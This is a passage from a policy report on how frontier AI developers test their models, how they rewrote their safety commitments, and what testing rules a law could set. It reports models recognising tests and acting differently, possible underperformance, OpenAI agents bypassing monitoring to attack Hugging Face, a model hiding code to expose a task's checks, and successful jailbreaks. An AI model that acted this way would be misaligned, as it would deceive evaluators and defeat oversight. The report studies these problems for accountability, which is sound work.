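A conscientious developer could deal with most of the choices described so far by spending more, trying several designs and publishing every score. But evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can change how the model behaves however honestly the developer runs the test, and a bigger budget doesn't remove it.

Models have been getting better at recognising tests for some time. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. The study used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and found that leading models were surprisingly good at telling them apart. In October 2025 Fortune reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often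 recognised its tests. During one that its evaluators called "somewhat clumsy", it said it would prefer everyone to be honest about what was happening. By early 2026 Bengio and colleagues considered the problem common enough that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

Testers can try to hide the signs of a test, but an agent with access to a computer can find many of them. In April 2026, AISI described putting an open-source agent in a sealed test environment on its research platform and taking steps to conceal where the agent was. The agent still identified the institute by name, identified one of the human operators, and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline.

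Knowing who is running the test may matter too. In August 2026 Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, published a study by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, of whether models treat people differently according to who they are. They ran Anthropic's Claude models in Claude Code, a programming tool that puts the user's email address in front of the model, and changed only the apparent user. There were 280 identities in four equal groups:

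- well-known people in AI, with a focus on safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers as the first group
- celebrities from outside AI
- ordinary members of the US public

The model did the same four tasks for each user identity, with 100 items in each version. It predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers, and responded to requests that were only possibly harmful. None of the tasks related to the user's identity.

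The average effects were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the problems. It also marked answers slightly lower. The effects were much larger for a few people. For Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. For the linguist Emily Bender, suspicion rose by 14 points. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but 8 of the 10 with the largest overall effects.

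Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families, including models from OpenAI, Google and Chinese developers. Confidence fell in 22 of the 24, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. The effect is therefore not limited to Anthropic's models, or explained only by an Anthropic employee's influence over them. Nobody knows the cause, but the researchers think companies probably did not train it in deliberately.

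The study shows that a result can depend on a detail most testers would leave out of a report, such as the email address on the account. Tests often use made-up names and companies, so they can miss behaviour that depends on a real person. The study doesn't show that models hide abilities from evaluators, because it measured models' stated confidence about hard problems, not how many they solved. Zhong and colleagues describe the effects as not obviously harmful in the cases they tried, but they worry that similar behaviour could lead models to perform below their ability in some tests.

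A developer that finds no mention of the user's identity in a new model's written reasoning has little evidence that the identity doesn't affect the model's behaviour. In the cross-model comparison, the older GLM-4.6 mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest Claude and GPT models mentioned it in less than 3%, although their behaviour still changed. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%.

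Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, as saying, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field." Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks evaluators need to sample what a model does when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of ordinary use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Sampling is also less useful before a model's release, when its main users are the developer's own staff. Invented users with addresses at AI organisations got the same kinds of changes as the famous researchers, only smaller, so even ordinary staff use may not show how the model will treat the public.

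## How developers have used their discretion so far

Developers can change a result by choosing the test, the budget and the scoring rule, but that doesn't mean they choose dishonestly, and outsiders seldom see enough of the testing to tell. Outsiders can see what companies promise in their safety frameworks, how those promises change, and whether companies appear to keep them when they release a new model. Two studies cover the promises, and most of the evidence on whether companies keep them comes from public disputes over particular models.

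### What the frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, six researchers at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and weighted them by importance. A framework scored 0% on any topic it ignored, and commitments worded as "we may" scored lower than those worded as "we will". The researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so a company can challenge any of them.

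Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

The companies lost many of these marks on evaluation. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for putting their capability thresholds in numbers, and the typical wording is "meaningful uplift" with no definition of how much is meaningful. Seven scored 10% or less for committing to evaluate at regular intervals. Five scored zero for matching their elicitation to what attackers could do, although OpenAI scored 90%. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

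A company that copied the best-scoring wording from its rivals on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would score 75% on governance, such as risk committees and internal audit, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. The researchers suggest that companies haven't adopted good governance practices that already exist, whereas good methods for evaluating AI risk may not exist yet. If so, the low marks on evaluation fit the defenders' view that nobody can yet write these rules well. The low marks on governance are harder to excuse, because banks and nuclear operators have long had the committees and auditors that most AI companies' frameworks leave out.

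Several frameworks also let a company relax its standards when its rivals do. The version of Anthropic's policy in the study allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same dangerous ability without those safeguards. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" an attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds would put careful companies at a disadvantage. But relative thresholds give each company a reason to weaken its standards when another does.

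The low scores are partly due to the criteria, which the researchers call aspirational. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, is the lead author of the paper that supplied the criteria. SaferAI also helped the Emirati company G42 with its framework, which came third with 24%. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, uses different criteria and ranks the companies in a different order, with Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%. The SaferAI study also scores documents rather than conduct, and a company may test more carefully than it promises to or fail to do what it promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a short system card) after committing to share its evaluation results.

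### How companies have rewritten their promises

During the study, xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks and loosened some commitments. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to outside red teaming of its safeguards, but the August version did not.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is a systematic search for such changes. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected nearly every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how firmly it bound them, what they would disclose, or what followed from a result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that this commitment had changed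 and in which direction.

Companies gave accounts of eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes. By a strict count, someone who read only those accounts would have missed 252 of the changes (64%). That count includes 134 changes where the company mentioned the commitment, or the general type of commitment, but not how it had changed. If those count as disclosed, the reader would have missed 118 (30%). In one case, Google DeepMind changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research from "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" to acceleration from "historical rates". The company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

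| Revision | Loosened, removed or moved | Tightened | Added | Missed by reader (strict) | Missed by reader (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
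| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account published | No account published |

When companies changed an existing commitment, they weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document 75% of the time (230 of 306 changes). They also added 173 new commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision. With those additions included, the 230 made up slightly less than half of all changes. A framework can grow longer while its older commitments weaken, which helps to reconcile Zhu's result with the Future of Life Institute's finding that the leading companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

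Readers of the companies' accounts would also have missed a larger share of the weakened commitments (70%) than of the strengthened ones (52%). Zhu thinks this fits Meyer and Rowan's theory that organisations display one thing and do another, but draws no conclusion about motive. The people who write changelogs may focus on the new parts because they are proudest of them.

The main weakness of the study is its coding. Zhu designed the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the data independently. Versions of Anthropic's Claude did the rest of the coding, and 165 of the 392 changes came from Anthropic's own revisions. Two other Claude models re-coded a sample and agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material. They agreed much less about whether a company had announced a change fully, partly or not at all, and the agreement score on that question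 was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all these disagreements were between "fully" and "partly", which affects the 64% figure but hardly affects the 30% figure. The 64% figure also falls to 49% if Zhu counts changed sections instead of changed commitments.

The 64% also leaves out five revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit. No law requires companies to publish one. SB 53 requires only the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change, and the justification doesn't have to list what changed. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list their changes.

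### OpenAI's ambiguous wording

The first dispute over SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it treated as High for cybersecurity. The safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists for that rating include protection against misalignment, meaning a model that works against its developer's intentions, when the company uses the model widely inside its own business. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a system that monitors the model's internal use but reviews its actions only afterwards. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks".

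The Midas Project concluded that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law. OpenAI said it was confident it complied, because the safeguard applies only to models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said its own wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified it in the system card.

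The line that requires the safeguard does not limit it to models with long-range autonomy. The neighbouring column of the same table, which explains the risk, does mention that capability: a model able to get around OpenAI's controls could undermine them "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". This wording gives OpenAI some support, as does the heading of the safeguards column, where they are labelled "guidelines". But another table in the framework already lists a misalignment report as the response when a High model has long-range autonomy, so the cybersecurity line would add very little if it had the same unstated condition. The critics' reading is more natural, though a court could still find the text unclear.

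OpenAI also treated uncertainty about hacking and autonomy in opposite ways. It rated the model High for hacking because it couldn't rule out that level of ability, though it had no definite evidence of it. It had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitutes such as the command-line test TerminalBench and its own experts' judgement, yet it treated the model as lacking the ability. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The High rating for hacking led to safeguards that OpenAI had spent months preparing, but it had not finished building the safeguards that caution about autonomy would have required. This is the pattern one would expect from the incentive argument, although it is only one case.

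After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether the misalignment safeguards were in place. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The attack shows that the danger described in OpenAI's framework, a model bypassing the company's test environment and monitoring, was real within six months of February. It doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the framework that month, because experimental models carried out the attack during testing.

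A second allegation followed in September, concerning the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI had published in May to meet SB 53. In it, OpenAI promises to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers. The cards do include results under OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework doesn't assess loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices align with regulation.

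This allegation is easier to judge than the first because anyone can check whether a system card lists a tier, without needing an expert to decide whether a test was good enough. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, in which case the dispute would be about what the law requires it to publish.

### A numerical limit at xAI and an upgrade at Google

xAI's August 2025 framework contained something rare, a numerical limit. According to Gallagher, the company would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher answers that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater with models that act on their own, as coding agents do. xAI later released Grok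 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. A margin of one point is smaller than the changes that question wording or repeated tries caused in several of AISI's tests.

The coding release came before SB 53 took effect, so it broke no Californian law. A similar release today would raise a legal question, at least if the framework made no exception for coding models. xAI could avoid the question by changing the limit first and publicly justifying the change. Zhu traced 44 material changes in xAI's June 2026 revision, which came after the law took effect, and found no published account of them. SB 53 doesn't define a "material modification", and Zhu doesn't accuse the company of a breach. But if the law's stricter duties apply to xAI, the missing justification looks easy for a regulator to check.

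Google's dispute was about when an upgrade becomes a new model. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the score on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2 rose to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher says that when the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had run further evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model. If Google ran the extra tests, it kept its promise to evaluate, and the complaint is that nobody outside the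 company could see the results in time.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic has a detailed voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a separate one for legal compliance, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as significantly thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The Midas Project is a critic of the company, but the SaferAI researchers also judged the voluntary policy more comprehensive and scored that one. A court can therefore hold Anthropic to the less demanding document. Unless Anthropic also misled the public, breaking the more detailed promises would probably not breach SB 53. An auditor who checked the company against the compliance framework would have little to test.

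The two documents also overlap in ways that are hard to follow. When Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy in February 2026, it moved its commitments on security audits into the compliance framework, but Zhu found that Anthropic's account of the revision never connected the two documents. Zhu groups commitments moved to another document with those that were loosened, though this move may have made the commitments legally stronger, because SB 53 makes the compliance framework binding. Anthropic has since updated that framework three times and withdrawn the earlier texts, so outsiders cannot check its changelog.

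The same rewrite dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause. Holden Karnofsky's remark about the pressure the old policy created comes from his explanation of the change. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky was defending the looser policy, so he had a reason to stress the pressure, but the admission doesn't flatter the company.

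A company can relieve such pressure by testing leniently, which outsiders may never notice, or by publicly giving up the threshold. Anthropic gave up the commitment publicly and explained its reasons at length, whereas xAI and Google DeepMind made changes without explaining them, according to the SaferAI researchers. But readers of Anthropic's explanation would have missed at least 27 of the 86 material changes in that revision.

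### Where companies did more than the law required

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, which gave critics their best evidence, also shows the company doing things that SB 53 doesn't require, such as giving early access to outside testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AISI. In about ten hours, AISI built a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. With up to 200 tries per request, the jailbreak worked on 78% of a set of forbidden hacking requests, and OpenAI published the figure.

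OpenAI also paid for 3,526 hours of red teaming of the program that blocks dangerous hacking requests, and published the poor results. The testers found six jailbreaks that worked on all six sample requests and 14 that worked on at least four. They also documented 132 cases in which the program failed to block something it should have. OpenAI released the model anyway because it judged the other safeguards sufficient. The outside testing wasn't entirely voluntary, because OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, but under the Code it could have published a summary without these numbers.

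OpenAI has also given its own models unwelcome ratings. In September it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. This counts against a simple version of the incentive argument, which implies that a company would try hardest to avoid that rating. But OpenAI still released the model. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development at that level only until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI itself decides whether the safeguards are adequate, which makes a Critical rating easier to admit.

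In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, said that the law should go further. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors. OpenAI made the proposal a month after the Hugging Face attack, when it had an obvious interest in looking responsible. Both motives are plausible, but neither makes the proposal bad.

### Enforcement under SB 53

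California does not appear to have brought any case under SB 53. When Nolan asked about the first allegation in February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so there may have been one that was not made public. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, and said the state was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly.

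The first page of the November lawsuit lists the laws it relies on, and SB 53 is not among them. The lawsuit accuses OpenAI of having "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to SB 53's central duty, but the state uses this accusation to argue that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading. The state used the Unfair Competition Law instead, which may be more useful. Xinhua reports that the state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices and restitution of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, whereas SB 53 mainly provides for a capped fine. The Unfair Competition Law also covers "unlawful" practices, which might let the state rely on a breach of SB 53 without suing under it.

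The complaint says that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Boone reported that OpenAI told the Associated Press it had dealt constructively with the attorney general's office. If the state is right, even an enforcer with subpoena powers has struggled to find out what happened in a company's tests, and readers of a public summary have much less to go on.

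SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, too short a time to judge its effect. The SaferAI scores mostly describe frameworks from 2025, and xAI's disputed release also came before the law. Zhu found that, on the strict reading, readers would have missed 60% of material changes in revisions from before 1 January 2026 and 67% in revisions from after it. One group had three revisions and the other had five, so the difference could easily be chance. The comparison gives no sign that the duty to justify changes has made them easier to spot, but it doesn't rule that out.

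The public cases are also a skewed sample. Most come from the Midas Project, which looks for breaches. Disputes begin only when a company has read its own rules leniently, so the sample leaves out stricter readings, such as OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High. Accusations also tend to involve promises precise enough to check, such as xAI's 50% limit or OpenAI's tiers. Cohere, which has the lowest score of the twelve, is not involved in any of these disputes, possibly because its framework promises so little.

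The cases concern missing tiers, delayed reports and safeguards that a rating should have triggered, all of which outsiders can see from published documents. None shows a company choosing a weak test to get a low score. Outsiders couldn't tell if a developer gave its model too few attempts or too small a budget unless it published those settings. The record is therefore better evidence about whether companies keep their written promises than about the quality of their evaluations, and it can't show how common compliance theater is.

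## What a rule could specify today

Outsiders struggle to judge developers' tests partly because neither the EU nor California requires developers to publish the settings they used. A legislature could start by requiring developers to publish them, and could go as far as naming the tests and the scores that trigger action. The table lists six kinds of rule, in rough order of how much they limit the developer's choices.

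| Rule | Judgement it closes | Left to the developer | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the report | None, but all three become visible | Every choice about testing | Voluntary standard for chemical and biological tests |
| Declared assumptions | Part of test design and elicitation | Which tests to run and how hard to try | Voluntary use for some OpenAI models |
| List of changes to commitments | None, but loosening becomes visible | How strict the commitments are | Ready to adopt; Anthropic has published some marked-up copies |
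| Minimum effort and conditions | Most of elicitation | Test design and interpretation | In the EU's voluntary Code |
| Methods from a standards body | Elicitation and much of test design | Most of interpretation | Guidance for automated tests, no binding standard |
| Fixed tests with pass marks | All three, for the risks tested | Anything the tests miss | Possible, but tests go out of date quickly |

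### Reporting what the developer did

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting question-based tests of chemical and biological ability, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Its 28 criteria cover most of the choices that can affect a score. A developer has to report the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation techniques, the number of runs and a comparison with human performance. It also has to state which results would rule the dangerous ability in or out, what would prove its conclusion wrong, and how much time staff had to interpret the results before release.

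McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A developer could still run the sham test on a model with every safeguard on. But it would have to publish the safeguards and the scoring method with the score, so a reader who knew them would not mistake the result for evidence of safety.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the STREAM standard to three reports published shortly before it: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report. None of the reports met the other seven, which include giving an example question, describing elicitation in full, and stating the conditions that would prove the conclusion wrong. All three researchers helped to write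 STREAM, so they had an interest in finding gaps. But they chose companies whose reports were unusually detailed, so the typical report was probably worse.

One of the reports shows that a test's format can hide a difference between models. OpenAI gave o3 an early version of SecureBio's virology problems in which the model picks a single answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models in the harder format it recommends, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Scores in the easier format had probably reached their ceiling. OpenAI stated which format it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation, but readers weren't warned that this format could hide an improvement.

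*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) takes a looser approach and accepts incomplete records, because evaluators have seldom adopted forms that they had to fill in by hand. Software collects published results and flags what is missing. In about 100,000 results for 5,816 models, 96.5% of model and measurement pairs lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, outsiders had supplied 16.6% of these settings and developers none.

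The collection includes general tests of skills such as mathematics and programming, so these figures aren't specific to safety evaluations. The software may also have missed details that a developer published elsewhere. Still, the figures weaken the defenders' hope that legislators can learn by comparing companies' methods. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time.

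Some details are too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, proposes publishing a study's main findings and limitations, sharing in-depth methods only within trusted networks, and keeping the model's specific weaknesses private. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then adds a statement to the public report. In the EU, the AI Office already receives far more information than the public does. California has no official who receives a more detailed version.

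A common reporting format would leave developers free to test in different ways. A Tech Policy Press essay on EU leverage called for the AI Office to publish a template before enforcement began in August 2026. The template would cover the model version, the evaluators' access, the elicitation methods, the statistics and the known limitations, so that a regulator in Tokyo could use a European result without repeating the test. Canada's AI Safety Institute gives similar advice in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series with the AI Office's safety unit and the French and Singaporean institutes. For biology, at least, a legislature could adopt a reporting rule now.

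### Assumptions and changes on the record

Even a complete report may not explain why the developer thinks its test was good enough. Barnett and Thiergart would make developers publish the assumptions behind a claim of safety and justify them to outside experts. They list three assumptions for an existing model: the testers have thought of every relevant way it could cause harm, a model that fails the test tasks could not do the dangerous task they stand in for, and the testers drew out the model's full ability. The paper lists seven more for claims about future models, including that warning signs will appear early enough for the developer to stop.

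OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra already contains an assumption of this kind, that novices mainly lack laboratory skill. Under Barnett and Thiergart's rule, OpenAI would still choose its own test but would have to defend the assumption behind it. An expert who thinks novices mainly lack materials could then contest that assumption.

Barnett and Thiergart call for halting development where the assumptions are not justified. Applied strictly, this would stop work on the most capable models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both worked, has long wanted that. A legislature that doesn't could keep the list and the expert review, and let the regulator decide what to do about a weak justification.

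OpenAI has already tried something similar. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it gave the company an "assurance checklist". METR reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers made it more confident that the results were not misleading. OpenAI supplied updated answers to a later questionnaire when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The method depends on honest answers, and a law requiring them could penalize false ones.

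Declared assumptions and thresholds are of little use if a developer can quietly replace them. Zhu proposed requiring companies to list their changes. But even the coders in Zhu's study often disagreed about whether a company had fully announced a change, so it would be simpler to require a marked-up copy showing every edit and to make companies keep old versions online. Neither requirement would improve the tests themselves, and a marked-up copy would reveal little if the company's framework was vague.

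### Minimum effort

Some minimum conditions are easy to write, and the EU's Code already has many of them, such as matching attackers' tools and getting around refusals. It is harder to specify how much effort is required without choosing a number that soon looks too low.

A law could set the required confidence level, and the number of repeated tries would then depend on the success rate to be ruled out. If a model fails n independent tries in a row, a tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, any success rate above roughly 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 straight failures, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299. The regulator could choose a rate for each danger, with a lower one for weapons than for petty fraud.

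This would not be expensive for a leading developer. AISI's long hacking runs cost about $10 each on average, so 59 tries at each of 100 tasks would cost about $59,000. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy network cost $168, so 59 tries would cost just under $10,000. Because tries are rarely independent, the rule would also have to require varied prompts and tools, and somebody would have to judge whether they were varied enough.

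A rule could treat token budgets similarly. A developer would keep raising the budget until the score levelled off. If the score never levelled off, the developer would publish the score at each budget.

A minimum testing period would be even simpler to specify. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, half the time that the Code treats as appropriate in most cases. METR called its work preliminary and did not intend it to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. A legal minimum of 20 business days would give evaluators more time, but developers would have to share models earlier or release them later.

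Two testers who make the same effort can still publish very different scores if they handle cheating differently. METR found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. For instance, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret checks. METR caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. A rule on effort therefore needs a companion rule that requires developers to publish the score both with the cheating counted and without it.

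### Methods from a standards body

A standards body could revise details like these more easily than a legislature could. The European standards bodies are working mainly on high-risk systems, so researchers at RAND, a think tank, have proposed a separate EU task force for evaluations of general-purpose models. Tech Policy Press lists four aims for the task force. Three of them, internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, are already in the Code. The fourth is portability, which means that a regulator in one country can use results from another. The researchers also identify a shortage of qualified evaluators, which standards alone cannot fix.

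Governments have moved faster with informal guidance. NIST issued a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2, in January 2026. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published step-by-step best practices for choosing a test, designing the protocol, experimenting with elicitation, and running and debugging the evaluation. The network's members include the EU, Britain, Japan and the United States.

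NAAIMES covers only tests that software can grade, so it excludes uplift studies and open-ended red teaming. It is also not binding. But Article 55 requires protocols that are standardised and state of the art, and the AI Office could cite NAAIMES, which comes from a network the EU belongs to, as evidence of what competent evaluators do. That would reduce the companies' influence over the meaning of "state of the art" without the years-long wait for a harmonised standard.

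El Filali and Bedar doubt that detailed rules can last, because evaluation is tied so closely to how each system is built. They call prescriptive regulation "fragile and quickly obsolete". El Filali works for G42, which has a safety framework. Their objection, like the defenders' warning about stale methods, is stronger against a statute than against guidance.

### Fixed tests and pass marks

The strictest rule would name the tests and the scores that count as dangerous. That works only if a test stays useful for at least as long as it takes to replace it, and METR has the best evidence on how long that is.

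METR's time horizons give the length of task that a model completes half the time, whereas AISI's use an 80% success rate. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, completed more than 80% of the suite. Because the model failed so few tasks, METR could estimate only that its horizon was about 12 hours and probably between 5.3 and 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) had forecast in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March thought this much too low. If a law had set its limit at 24 hours, METR could not have determined whether the model exceeded it.

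METR then built a harder suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2.6 in the five months that Zero Energy took to build, tenfold in a year and about a thousandfold in three years.

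Longer tasks are also harder to calibrate. Faisal notes that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's method by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. But the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were wrong by as much as people differ from one another, so a model measured at 24 hours might really be at 10 or 55. METR can therefore estimate how fast models are improving more confidently than it can estimate any one model's horizon, and a pass mark depends on the horizon.

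A score may also overstate what a model can do outside the test. Faisal reports that OpenAI's models do worse on the tasks the company's employees give them than on METR's original suite, where software can check the answers.

People have to write the tests for now, though AI might eventually write replacements as fast as models outgrow them. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the best recent models, such as Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

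### The sceptics' objection

Some sceptics think that no specification, however often it is updated, can show that a model's abilities stay below a safe limit. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, argued this in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), partly on grounds of cost. Timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, and the tasks may be too easy for new models by the time they are ready. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of the tests Anthropic had used to rule out its next threshold for automating research, so the company relied instead on a survey of 16 of its own researchers, who said that the model could not replace an entry-level colleague.

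The METR employee predicted that by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier would be able to rule out dangerous abilities in a leading model. Among the alternatives, uplift studies take months, forecasters may know too little, and outsiders may distrust a company's survey of its own staff. More fundamentally, models may become dangerous, and then an accurate test would offer no reassurance.

By December 2026 the prediction looked closer to coming true in hacking than in biology. Two OpenAI models had beaten AISI's hardest network, though GPT-6 Astra failed all of Irregular's Elite challenges and reached none of OpenAI's four marks for the Critical biological threshold. Such failures are weak evidence of safety, and the sceptics are probably right that no test a law could name would prove a model safe.

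A law can use a pass mark without treating a lower score as proof that a model is safe. It could require safeguards for any model that reaches the mark and still require developers of models that fall short to test them adequately by other means. A developer that trained its model to fail the official test would avoid the automatic safeguards but not the wider duty to test. Tests that models have outgrown would also do less harm. The leading models all score far above both companies' marks on SecureBio's virology problems, so a rule based on those marks would keep their safeguards on. The drawback is that small, cheap models will eventually reach the same scores, and unless officials updated the rule, it would then cover developers that legislators never had in mind.

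### Rejecting a useless test

An official can reject a bad test without knowing what an ideal one looks like. The proportionality that EU law requires of the AI Office has three parts: a demand must be suitable for its aim, no heavier than necessary, and balanced against the burden it imposes. Mougan and colleagues worked out what "suitable" could mean for an AI evaluation and suggested four criteria:

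- Realistic: the test reflects real conditions, such as incomplete information.
- Sensitive: the score changes when the model's ability does, so the test is neither so easy that every model passes nor so hard that every model fails.
- Specific: the test measures abilities that matter to the risk in question.
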